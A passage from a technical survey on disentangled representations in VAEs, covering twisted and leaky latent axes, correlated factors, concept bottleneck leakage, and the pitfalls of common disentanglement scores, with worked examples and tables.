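Consistency and restrictiveness are strongly correlated in these models, though no theorem requires it. Shu and colleagues conclude that the correlation must come from an inductive bias in the networks. They count supervision as sufficient only if some learning algorithm can use it to succeed on every data process their assumptions allow, so a helpful bias in the networks does not count as a guarantee.

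Researchers who label one factor and find it disentangled may therefore attribute the disentanglement entirely to the labels, when the labels were only partly responsible. As an example, Shu and colleagues cite work by Siddharth and colleagues that gives the decoder true labels.

The result may not fully carry over to VAEs. A GAN has no encoder, so Shu and colleagues trained one afterwards on generated images and measured both properties on that encoder. A VAE trains its encoder and decoder together under a different loss, so training may favor different solutions.

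### Why a VAE may avoid the twist

One preference specific to VAEs comes from the encoder's diagonal Gaussian. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, studied VAEs whose decoder models very little pixel noise. They proved that with the best possible encoder, the loss approaches the exact negative log-likelihood plus an extra cost:

$$c(z) = \sum_k \ln\Big\|\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k}\Big\| - \ln|\det J|$$

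Here $J$ is the matrix of the derivatives $\partial g/\partial z_k$, which describe how the image changes along each latent axis. The penalty is zero only if different axes change the image in perpendicular directions. Fitting a diagonal Gaussian to a tilted ellipse gives the same penalty, here computed at each point of a nonlinear decoder.

Reizinger and colleagues do not discuss labelled axes, so applying their formula to the twisted decoder is an inference rather than a published result. The twisted and straight models produce the same images and the same labels, which leaves only $c$ to separate them. Suppose that size and the two positions change the image in perpendicular directions, and that size changes it $a$ times as strongly as position does. The straight decoder then has no extra cost. For a shape at distance $r$ from the centre, with $k$ in radians, the twisted decoder's cost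 is

$$c = \tfrac12 \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{k^2 r^2}{a^2}\Big)$$

| Twist per unit of size | Average cost with $a = 1$ | Average cost with $a = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.03 nats | 0.001 nats |
| 90 degrees | 0.74 nats | 0.08 nats |

A diagonal encoder therefore favours the straight solution, but the advantage can be tiny. A twist of 10 degrees per unit still moves a shape through 40 degrees between sizes −2 and 2. The advantage also shrinks when the named quantity strongly affects the pixels, because the sideways movement is then a small part of the total change.

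The preference can even favor the wrong factors. Suppose the true factors are a shape's size and its position in the room, and the camera turns as the shape grows. Size and position in the picture change the image in perpendicular directions, so that pair incurs no penalty. But position in the picture depends on both size and position in the room. The VAE would tend to learn size and position in the picture, and changing its size dimension alone would also move the shape in the room.

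The proof also assumes as many latent axes as pixels, an encoder that reaches the optimum, and noise close to zero. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) starts from an exact identity that holds even when the noise is not close to zero. The identity relates the encoder's covariance to the decoder's derivatives, averaged over the encoder's Gaussian. A diagonal covariance therefore encourages the latent axes to have perpendicular effects on the decoder's output on average, but the derivatives at a single point can differ from that average.

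In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) replaced the diagonal Gaussian in a beta-VAE with a distribution that can tilt and bend. The average for Shapes3D on a common disentanglement score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.53 to 0.18. But the scores of the ten models with the diagonal Gaussian had a standard deviation of 0.30, so some did far better than others.

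In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) deliberately made the preference fail by slightly altering the images in standard datasets, leaving the factors intact but changing how the pixels vary. The leading VAE methods no longer disentangled the factors, while a non-variational method did as well as before. None of these experiments used a labelled axis, so nobody has measured how often a VAE with one ends up twisted.

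### Newer guarantees

Simon and colleagues assume that the true factors always change the image in perpendicular directions, and they require the model to do the same. Under some further conditions, they prove that unlabelled data can identify the factors up to order and a separate rescaling of each. For independent factors, the proof allows at most one Gaussian factor, so it does not cover the three-Gaussian example. For dependent factors, it requires a bounded range in which every combination of values can occur. Both versions also rule out certain joint effects of several factors. Labels for one quantity cannot show whether a dataset meets these conditions.

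Methods for scarce labels usually learn the axes first and use the labels only to name them. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that the number of labelled examples needed to name the axes grows only logarithmically with the number of axes. Their proof assumes that each axis already follows one true factor and that the axes are not too strongly correlated.

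The twisted encoder breaks the first of these assumptions, but size labels would not reveal this because axis 1 fits them perfectly. Detecting it would take position labels, since axis 2 has a correlation of only 0.29 with horizontal position when $k$ is 90 degrees per unit.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested their method on learned axes that only roughly met the assumption. The axes came from the encoder of an iVAE, the model with a label-dependent prior, applied to images of rendered 3D objects. With a linear fit, the method assigned 45% of the concepts to the wrong axis when it had 10 labelled examples, 24% with 20 and none with 100. Even with 100 examples, though, the correctly matched axes did not measure their concepts accurately. They explained 43% of the variation in the concepts on average, and 10,000 examples raised this only to 48%. A neural network in place of the linear fit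 reached 74%.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) offers a partial guarantee when the data support one for only some quantities. It relies on comparing classes of data to identify concepts that vary enough between them, but this can't identify concepts that similar classes share. A model might therefore have a guarantee for one of its named axes but not for another.

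## Information that ends up on the wrong axis

The twisted model had no information about size on its leftover axes, yet moving along its size axis also changed the shape. Leakage is a different fault, in which an axis carries information about a quantity it should not encode. The leftover axes may hold a second copy of the size, which weakens the named axis's control and defeats an audit. Or the size axis may also carry information about colour, which corrupts its readings of size.

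### Copies on the leftover axes

A label loss trains the encoder to put size on the named axis, but no term prevents it from also encoding size on other axes. The KL penalty increases with any encoded information, including duplicates, but the increase can be small. Suppose size is a standard Gaussian, and the decoder needs an estimate of it with an error standard deviation of 0.1 to rebuild the image well.

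| Arrangement | KL on the named axis | KL on a leftover axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named axis precise, leftover axis idle | 2.3 nats | 0 | 2.3 nats |
| Named axis vague, leftover axis precise | 0.5 nats | 2.3 nats | 2.8 nats |

In the second row, the mean on the named axis equals the size, which satisfies the label loss, but the standard deviation stays at 1. This duplicate of the size adds only 0.5 nats to the KL term. If the model first learns to reconstruct images from the leftover axes, the loss does little to shift it to the named axis later.

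The named axis barely controls the size of the drawn shape. A decoder that minimises squared error weights the two noisy values by their precision, so raising the value on the named axis by one unit enlarges the shape by only about 0.01 units, even though the encoder's mean on that axis still measures size perfectly.

Gordon Rodríguez, in *On Disentanglement and Mutual Information in Semi-Supervised Variational Auto-Encoders*, found this failure in a model of about 1,700 face photographs, 15% of them labeled. The named parts of the code were the person's identity and the angle of the light, and 20 unnamed axes held the rest. Changing the identity changed the decoded face as intended, but changing the lighting axis had no effect on the decoder's output. Gordon Rodríguez explains that the network can learn to predict the label and to rebuild the image as two separate tasks.

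Cutting the leftover axes from 20 to 2 restored control of the lighting in the example images but raised the reconstruction error from 0.70% to 1.05%. Another remedy was to draw random codes, decode them, encode the results, and reward the model for recovering the original lighting value. At medium strength, this cut the encoder's lighting error from 17.6% to 7.2% but barely improved control, so measuring lighting more accurately on the named axis did not make the decoder use that axis.

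### A Gaussian code that reveals the label

Many builders want the leftover axes to encode only "style", such as the slant of a handwritten digit, and not which digit it is. They often train the model so that the leftover codes, taken over the whole dataset, approximately follow a standard Gaussian. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026) prove in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* that a good match is not evidence that the codes leave out the digit's identity, though these builders treat it as such.

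Bach and colleagues describe a worst case in which they cut a standard Gaussian into ten slices of equal probability and give each digit its own slice. The values over the whole dataset are still exactly Gaussian, so any distance from the standard Gaussian computed only from the overall distribution is zero. Yet each value identifies its digit with certainty, so the code carries the maximum information about the digit, $\ln 10$ or about 2.3 nats. They do not claim that trained models look like this.

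The leak matters when someone asks the model for a particular digit. The usual procedure draws a named code $z_c$ from the prior for that digit and, independently, a leftover code $z_s$ from the standard Gaussian. During training, however, the decoder only ever received two codes from the same image. For a digit $y$, the average gap between the codes that the encoder produces and the codes that this procedure draws is

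$$M = I(z_c;z_s\,|\,y) + \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_c|y)\,\|\,p(z_c|y))\big] + I(z_s;y) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_s)\,\|\,p(z_s)\big)$$

None of the four terms can be negative, so the gap closes only when all of them are zero.

| Term | Zero when | How Bach and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| $I(z_c;z_s\,\vert\,y)$ | the two codes are independent among images of one digit | compare real pairs of codes with pairs shuffled within the digit |
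| $\mathbb{E}_y[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_c\vert y)\,\Vert\,p(z_c\vert y))]$ | the named codes for each digit match their prior | a distance already in the training loss |
| $I(z_s;y)$ | the leftover code reveals nothing about the digit | train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the digit |
| $\mathrm{KL}(q(z_s)\,\Vert\,p(z_s))$ | the leftover code is Gaussian overall | maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples |

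The usual Gaussian check covers only the last row. Even a large mismatch doesn't necessarily spoil the images, because the decoder may be insensitive to the part of the code where it occurs.

Bach and colleagues applied these measurements to models trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A probe that guessed at random would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Distance from a Gaussian (MMD) | Probe accuracy | Generated images showing the requested digit |
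|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.0002 | 87% | – |
| WAE-MMD | 0.0576 | 93% | – |
| β-TCVAE | 0.0002 | 74% | – |
| FactorVAE | 0.0009 | 76% | – |
| Case-study model | 0.0013 | 100% | 16% |

The top four models have a single undivided code, which is supposed to contain the digit, so their scores are not examples of leakage. They do show that a nearly Gaussian code can contain a lot of label information. Penalising dependence between axes, as the β-TCVAE and FactorVAE do, did not remove the digit information either.

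The case-study model is designed to encode the digit in 64 latent dimensions and style in another 128. It is a Wasserstein autoencoder, a relative of the VAE that matches the overall distribution of codes to the prior instead of penalising each image's Gaussian for differing from it. The model looked excellent by the usual measures. Its reconstructions were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and clustering the digit codes recovered the digits with 99% accuracy. But when prompted to generate a particular digit, it produced the right one only 16% of the time, as measured by a separate classifier trained on real images. Most of the wrong images were clean, legible digits, and 8s were especially common.

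Bach and colleagues tested which code the decoder was using by combining the named code of one image with the leftover code of an image of a different digit. In 96.5% of these swaps, the output showed the digit from the leftover code.

Such pairs are unusual inputs for the decoder, but the researchers conclude that this explains at most part of the effect. Mixed pairs were farther from the training pairs than swaps within one digit were, at 2.1 times the normal distance compared with 1.2 times. But when the researchers gradually moved the leftover code from one digit to another, the output changed identity about 38% of the way along, before the pair had become that unusual.

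In a VAE, unlike in this model, the average KL on the leftover axes limits how much information they can carry about the digit. This limit rarely helps in practice, because identifying the digit takes only 2.3 nats and a useful style code usually holds more.

### Repairs that leave something behind

Bach and colleagues tried several ways of removing the digit from the leftover code. One matches the codes of each digit to the Gaussian separately. Another, the "fair autoencoder", also aligns the codes of different digits. A third penalises a general measure of statistical dependence. A fourth, gradient reversal, trains the encoder against a classifier trained to recover the digit, much as Lample and colleagues did for faces.

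| Repair | Probe accuracy | Dependence between the two codes within a digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0037 |
| Match each digit to the Gaussian | 43% | 0.0043 |
| Fair autoencoder | 46% | 0.0042 |
| Dependence penalty | 37% | 0.0041 |
| Gradient reversal | 21% | 0.0044 |
| Match each digit, and penalise dependence within digits | 40% | 0.0016 |

Gradient reversal brought probe accuracy closest to chance, but it was still twice the chance level. A linear probe can also miss information that a more flexible classifier would find. None of the first four repairs reduced the dependence within each digit, which is a separate term in the gap. Only the repair aimed at that term did, and its probe accuracy remained high. The table comes from single training runs, but five repeated runs of several of these repairs gave similar values for the dependence.

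Matching each digit to the Gaussian raised the share of correctly generated digits from 16% to 66%. Another fix, which needs no retraining, is to draw the leftover code from a Gaussian fitted to the requested digit's own training images. This raised the share to 97% on MNIST, but only from 9% to 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Reusing the leftover codes of real images from the requested class raised the CIFAR-10 share to 88%.

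These sampling fixes produce the right picture by supplying a leftover code that already contains the class. They do not make the named code control the output, so changing only the named code of an existing image still fails, as it did in the swap test.

The leak also persisted when Bach and colleagues changed the code sizes, the prior or the training schedule, or removed the auxiliary classifier, one change at a time. Probe accuracy never fell below 93% on MNIST or 44% on CIFAR-10. Shrinking the leftover code lowered it most, particularly on CIFAR-10, although part of the drop may have occurred because the model represented everything less well.

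### Extra information on the named axis

Unrelated information leaks onto the named axis for a different reason. Labels fix a value on that axis only to within some tolerance, and the encoder can reduce reconstruction error by storing other information within that tolerance.

Suppose a size axis has three well-separated target values and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the encoder shifts every red shape up by 0.1 and every blue shape down by 0.1, a decoder can distinguish the two colours about 98% of the time once the size is known. The shift adds 0.005 nats to the KL penalty and at most 0.00125 nats to a cross-entropy label loss of weight 1, or 0.125 nats at a weight of 100. Colour affects so many pixels that encoding it can lower the reconstruction term by far more than these increases.

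A leftover axis could store the colour instead, but telling two equally common colours apart on a new axis takes about 0.7 nats. The best solution for Kalinin's simplified VAE likewise puts a class and a continuous factor on one axis. Removing leftover axes, as Gordon Rodríguez did to restore control of the lighting, may therefore move more unnamed information onto the named axes.

### Lessons from models that predict from concepts

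Most research on this direction of leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers rather than VAEs. In these models, one network scores an image on named concepts, such as "black wings", and another uses those scores to predict a label, such as the bird's species. People use the scores to explain a prediction, or correct a score by hand to see how the prediction changes.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that the training loss only measures how well each component predicts its concept. A component that encoded the entire image could predict its concept perfectly, but changing its value by hand might then alter other information that the second network uses.

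*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) tested the problem in a model much closer to the VAEs discussed here. A GlanceNet has named axes trained with a cross-entropy label loss, unnamed axes for reconstruction, and a prior with a separate Gaussian for each class. Its classifier uses only the named axes.

One experiment repeats an earlier test of concept bottleneck models. The researchers trained two concepts, "4" and "5", using only images of those digits. They then asked whether the two values could separate the other eight digits into odd and even. Neither concept should help, so any success above guessing counts as leakage:

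$$\text{leakage} = 2\,\big|\text{accuracy} - \tfrac12\big|$$

In another experiment, the training images varied in shape, size and rotation, but hardly in position. The test was to tell whether a shape lay near a chosen point, using only the axes for shape, size and rotation.

| Model | Leakage, odd or even digits | Leakage, position of a shape |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | about 28% | 80% |
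| GlanceNet without its rejection step | about 30% | 98% |
| Full GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

A leakage of 98% means the classifier was right 99% of the time. The VAE-based model leaked at least as much as the ordinary concept model, even though GlanceNets generally scored better at matching axes to factors when trained on varied data. Marconato and colleagues attribute the leak to a change in the data. Position was almost constant during training, so training never determined how the named axes should respond to it, and more labels for shape and size would not have helped.

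GlanceNets defend against leakage by rejecting unfamiliar images, which are those whose codes lie too far from every class centre or that the decoder reconstructs poorly. In the digit experiment, this rejected about 85% of the test images. The score treats each rejection as a random guess, so measured leakage falls as rejections rise. Rejection protects users from predictions on unfamiliar images, but it doesn't change the encoder, and the axes still carry the extra information.

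A general measurement has to allow for quantities that really do go together. Parisini and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separate leakage about another concept from leakage about the final answer, and subtract what the true concept would reveal anyway. If $\hat c_i$ is the model's value for concept $i$, $c_i$ its true value, $c_j$ another concept and $y$ the final answer, the two quantities are

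$$I(\hat c_i;c_j) - I(c_i;c_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat c_i;y) - I(c_i;y)$$

Suppose half the shapes are large, and 90% of the large shapes but only 10% of the small ones are red. The true size then carries 0.37 nats of information about colour. A size axis that also carries 0.37 nats about colour has no excess, and one that carries 0.60 nats has an excess of 0.23 nats.

To keep excess information out of each component, Almudévar and colleagues add a KL penalty that pulls the component towards a Gaussian chosen by its concept label. The Conceptual VAE uses essentially the same penalty on its named axes, but some information about size still showed up in the variances on its colour axis. Almudévar and colleagues fix the variance, so it can't carry such information. Their model also doesn't have to reconstruct an image, so it benefits less from storing extra detail. In a VAE, extra detail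 can improve reconstruction, and the penalty has to outweigh that gain. If the labels are words, a very strong penalty would also erase differences between shapes that share a label, so every "large" shape would get the same reading.

Some researchers question whether all leakage is harmful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will be inaccurate unless it gets the missing information elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign if the model still responds correctly when a user sets the concepts by hand, and proposes training models for that situation.

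In a VAE, this is a good argument for having leftover axes explicitly set aside for the missing information. It is a weaker argument for putting that information on an axis named "size", and it does not help an auditor who needs a sensitive attribute to be absent. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts can harm fairness and privacy, but treats them as a general problem of neural networks.

### When large shapes are usually red

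Correlated quantities add another cause of wrong names. Here the label loss itself can reward the encoder for reading the wrong thing.

Suppose size and redness are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.9. The images are blurred, so the outline gives the size with an error of 0.5. The best estimate of size from both clues weights redness by 0.51 and the outline by 0.43, so an encoder trained on accurate size labels would learn to rely more on colour than on the outline. For a shape one unit below average in size and one unit above average in redness, it would return a size of about 0.08, slightly above average.

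| What the size axis uses | Mean squared error, same correlation | Mean squared error, size and colour unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Outline and colour | 0.11 | 0.63 |

An encoder that uses colour would score better on a test set with the same correlation, and its weakness would show only on images that break the pattern. If size were perfectly visible, using colour would not reduce the label loss further, but an encoder might still use it if colour were easier to learn.

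Correlation also affects training without labels. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. People can imagine either one changing alone, but a model trained only on the correlated data may combine them into a single "size" axis.

If the factors are correlated but the axes are independent under the prior, a model that matches the data perfectly provably cannot be disentangled. For example, if foot length and height had separate axes that were sampled independently, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they appear in the data. For two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8, perfectly separated and precise axes would add about 0.5 nats per image to the KL penalty. A prior that depends on labels can avoid this extra penalty, because correlated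 labels make the axes correlated too.

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, most of them without labels, on standard datasets in which they had correlated one pair of factors. In Shapes3D, for example, they linked an object's size to the viewing angle. They sampled the two factors' values so that high values of one usually came with high values of the other. The probability of a pair fell off on either side of a straight line like a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, measured relative to the factors' range, so a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. They then scored how hard the two factors were to separate in the learned code, with higher scores meaning more mixing.

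| Width of the band, $\sigma$ | Score for size and angle | Typical score for other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (strongest correlation) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 |

When size and angle were strongly correlated, one axis usually followed the line along which they changed together, and another followed the smaller variation across that line, so neither could accurately be called "size". The effect was in the same direction but much smaller in the other two datasets, where the strongest correlation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 in one and from 0.16 to 0.20 in the other.

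The mixed axes still contained the information about both factors. One of these models could rebuild objects with combinations of size and angle that had never occurred in training. The mixing could therefore be reduced by fitting a linear regression from the two axes to the true factors and replacing the axes with its predictions. With only 100 labelled images, this lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next. Linear regression failed in some cases, such as when the mixture was spread over more than two axes or when a factor, like colour, had no natural order.

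Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor worked better still. The models often separated the factors perfectly, although the factors were still correlated across the pairs. When two factors are closely correlated, one can change only slightly while the other stays fixed, but that small change was apparently enough for the models to separate them.

### What independent axes cost

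Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) prove in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* that forcing the axes to be independent, as a remedy for correlation, makes them poorer measurements. They start from a learned code and, under different restrictions, look for the linear remixing that correlates each axis most strongly with its own quantity.

If the original axes measure size and redness perfectly, and these have a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give the following correlations.

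| Restriction | Size axis with size | Size axis with redness | Size axis with redness axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Axes uncorrelated with each other | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Each axis uncorrelated with the other quantity | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |

If larger shapes in the data tend to be redder, forcing the axes to be uncorrelated makes a perfect size axis imperfect, and it still carries some information about redness. The strictest restriction removes the size axis's correlation with redness, but the axis then measures only the part of size that redness cannot predict. A large red shape could get an average reading because its size is normal for something so red. The name "size" would be misleading, and the two axes would also be strongly negatively correlated.

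Under the theorem, the restrictions follow this order for any number of quantities, and the loss disappears when the quantities are unrelated and the axes start out accurate. The theorem covers only linear remixing and linear correlation. Łazęcka and Szczurek found the same order when they remixed the codes of three large pretrained image models.

### When a correlation is correct

Since even a perfect size axis correlates with redness when large objects really are redder, the correlation is a fault only if it remains among objects of the same true size. For a size axis $z$, the condition is

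$$I(z;\text{colour}\,|\,\text{size}) = 0$$

A perfect size axis passes this test, but the encoder that combined outline and colour fails because it gives redder shapes higher readings even when their sizes are equal. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke and Vicol, 2021) builds the same idea into training by penalising only the dependence that remains between parts of the code once the attributes are known. It reports that the resulting models perform better when the correlation changes.

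The test needs objects of the same size in different colours, so it cannot be run on data where every large object is red. Coarse labels can also make a good axis look faulty. If the largest of the objects labelled "large" are also the reddest, an axis that measures exact size will seem to encode colour as well. The baseline that Parisini and colleagues subtract has the same weakness when the labels are less precise than the axis.

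If income differs between groups, an accurate income axis also contains some information about group membership. That correlation is correct, but it can still be a problem for an auditor.

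## Disentanglement scores and when they mislead

Researchers often summarise how well a model separates its factors in a single number, usually between 0 and 1. Five such scores are common, and all of them compare axis values with the true factors, so they need a dataset where those factors are known. None of them uses the decoder, so even a perfect score is not evidence that an axis controls anything.

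### Five scores for one code

Suppose images vary in size, redness, horizontal position and vertical position, all independent standard Gaussians. A code has one named axis for each. The two position axes are perfect, but the size axis returns 0.8 × size + 0.6 × redness, and the redness axis returns 0.8 × redness − 0.6 × size. The axes and factors then have these correlations:

| Axis | Size | Redness | Horizontal | Vertical |
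|---|---|---|---|---|
| "size" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| "redness" | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| "horizontal" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "vertical" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *mutual information gap* (MIG) measures how much more the best axis reveals about a factor $f$ than the second-best axis does, as a share of the factor's entropy $H(f)$:

$$\mathrm{MIG}(f) = \frac{I(z_{\text{best}};f) - I(z_{\text{second}};f)}{H(f)}$$

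*GDLAM* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates mutual information by sorting each continuous variable into 20 equally full bins. The entropy of size is then $\ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats. For two Gaussian variables, a correlation of $r$ corresponds to mutual information of $-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)$ nats, so the size axis carries about 0.51 nats about size and the redness axis about 0.22. Dividing the gap of 0.29 nats by the entropy gives size a MIG of about 0.10.

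The *separated attribute predictability* (SAP) score is a similar gap, but it compares how well latent dimensions predict a factor. According to *Decafs* (2026), it uses correlation for continuous factors and a decision tree for discrete ones. With squared correlations, the score for size is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

*DCI* stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. A probe learns to predict every factor from all the axes, and $R_{ik}$ records how important axis $i$ is for predicting factor $k$. With $K$ factors, the disentanglement of axis $i$ is

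$$D_i = 1 + \frac{\sum_k p_{ik}\ln p_{ik}}{\ln K}, \qquad p_{ik} = \frac{R_{ik}}{\sum_j R_{ij}}$$

An axis's disentanglement score is 1 when the axis matters for only one factor and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. Łazęcka and Szczurek use absolute regression coefficients as importances. By that measure, the size axis has an importance of 0.8 for size and 0.6 for redness, so its disentanglement score is 0.51. The overall score averages the axes' scores, giving more weight to axes with more total importance. Completeness applies a similar formula to one factor's importances across the axes, and informativeness measures how well the probe predicts.

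The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each factor with a different axis, choosing the pairs that give the largest total correlation:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac1K \max_\pi \sum_k \big|\mathrm{corr}(f_k, z_{\pi(k)})\big|$$

Here $\pi$ is the pairing. The *R² of a probe* is the share of a factor's variance that the probe can predict from all the axes together. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports both MCC and R², using a linear regression or a small neural network as the probe. It also reports a rank-based version of MCC, which stays the same if an axis stretches its factor unevenly but keeps the factor's values in order.

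| Score | Entry for size | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| SAP | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| MCC | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| R² of a probe on all axes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average is higher than the entry for size in every row except the last, and adding perfect axes would raise it further without improving the size axis. Anyone who plans to rely on one named axis therefore needs that axis's own entry or, better, the whole table of axes against factors. *LatentVerse* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating latent codes, shows pictures of how information about the labels spreads over the dimensions alongside its scores.

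Even a single entry depends on which factors the researchers listed. The size axis would have a disentanglement of 0.01 if they listed only size and redness, and 0.70 if they listed ten factors, because the formula divides by $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of factors listed.

### Which claim a score supports

| Score | What it compares | What a high entry for size supports |
|---|---|---|
| MIG, SAP | best and second-best axis for size | no other single axis carries much about size |
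| DCI disentanglement | the size axis's importance for each factor | the size axis carries little else |
| MCC | size and the axis paired with it | that axis measures size |
| R² of a probe | size and the whole code | the code contains size somewhere |

MIG and SAP can be high even when the named axis also encodes another factor. Suppose three sizes and three shapes occupy nine separate stretches of one axis, and no other axis carries either factor. Size and shape then both have a perfect mutual information gap. This case is realistic, since Shi's models tended to put shape and size on one axis. DCI disentanglement would reveal the sharing, but it would not reveal a copy of size on a leftover axis, because an axis that carries only size also gets a perfect score.

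A large gap may also arise because an unnamed axis encodes size much more precisely than the axis named "size", so a reader needs to know which axis scored highest.

Latents can predict the underlying factors with a high R² even when each axis thoroughly mixes those factors. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a beta-VAE trained on simulated speech that varied in vowel and speaker. The model's DCI informativeness was 0.81, but its disentanglement was only 0.06.

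A probe can even succeed by using a different quantity from the one it is meant to predict. Ziogas and colleagues tried to predict the clinical stage of a motor neurone disease from patients' speech recordings. Probes using their own model's latent code reached accuracies of up to 0.86 when the same patients appeared in the training and test data. But each patient had only one stage, so recognising the speaker was enough. On patients who were not in the training data, the accuracies for all the models fell to between 0.27 and 0.34, no better than always guessing the most common stage.

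### Means or samples

A VAE's encoder returns a Gaussian, so researchers have to decide whether to score its mean or random samples from it, and this choice can change the result completely. Ziogas and colleagues use the mean.

The KL penalty compressed the size axis to means between −0.40 and 0.40, with a standard deviation of 1 around each mean. The means have a rank correlation of 1 with size, but the samples have a correlation of only about 0.22. Because correlation ignores scale, an axis that is almost inactive can still score perfectly on its means.

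The choice also matters when a leftover axis holds a copy of the named quantity. Suppose the mean on both axes follows size exactly, but the standard deviation is 1 on the named axis and 0.1 on the leftover axis.

| Values scored | Squared correlation, named axis | Squared correlation, leftover axis | SAP for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Samples | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The score of zero on the means correctly reflects the copy. On the samples, the leftover axis ranks first, so the score of 0.49 misleadingly suggests moderately good separation.

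Means are the right choice for testing measurement, because people read the means. Samples are closer to what the decoder receives during training.

*Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) found differences of at most 1.5% between classifiers trained on samples, on means with standard deviations, and on the most likely codes. Those classifiers used the whole code, so they could compensate for noise on one axis with information from another. The result therefore provides little evidence about the score of a single axis.

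### Scoring codes with known answers

When a trained model gets a surprising score, either the model or the score may be at fault. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, removed this ambiguity by constructing the codes themselves. They drew random factors and transformed them with known formulas, without images or training, so any wrong score had to come from the score. They proposed four properties that a good score should have:

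- It depends only on the encoder, and stays the same when the factors become more or less correlated.
- It is 1 if the code recovers every factor that can vary freely, and less than 1 if the code misses one.
- It does not change when a code gains extra axes but represents the same factors equally well.
- It is close to 0 for a code of random noise.

No score they tested has all four.

| Score | Unaffected by correlated factors | Counts only freely varying factors | Unaffected by extra axes | Near 0 for noise |
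|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | no | no | no | no |
| R² of a probe | yes | partly | no | yes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | no | partly |
| MIG | no | no | no | partly |

The paper's overview figure describes R² as robust to extra axes, which contradicts its summary table. The table fits the experiments better, because R² collapsed for one type of nonlinear code with extra axes.

**Correlated factors.** Suppose the size axis returns size + $\varepsilon$ × redness, and the redness axis returns redness + $\varepsilon$ × size. If size and redness have a correlation of $\rho$, Joshi and colleagues' formula for the correlation between each axis and its own quantity is

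$$r = \frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, each axis is an almost equal mixture of size and redness. The MCC is 0.74 when the two are unrelated, 0.88 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 0.98 when $\rho$ is 0.9. The score approaches 1 as $\rho$ does, although the encoder has not changed. Scoring the encoder on images with independent factors avoids this inflation, but that is rarely possible with real data.

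DCI disentanglement falls almost to zero when the axes mix factors substantially, even if the code keeps all the information. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. R² is suitable for checking whether the code contains the factors, but not for checking whether a single axis can be relied on, because a probe can undo the mixing and R² is then 1 whether the axes are mixed or separate.

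For a linear mixture of five factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 axes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although every axis still mixed the factors. MCC can instead be too low when several axes encode one factor, for example as its sine and cosine. It fell from about 0.85 with two axes per factor to 0.65 with ten, although the axes together determined each factor exactly. MCC would therefore penalise a model for representing hue on two axes, even though this avoids having to cut the hue circle to fit it on one axis.

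MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement all stayed stable when the extra axes were plain copies of single factors. Joshi and colleagues count this stability as a strength, but it is a weakness for anyone who needs to detect such copies.

**Noise.** With half as many axes as samples and one axis per factor, MCC gave pure noise a score of 0.83. A chance correlation between two unrelated variables is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ samples. MCC searches $m$ axes for the best match, which raises the expected value to roughly

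$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}$$

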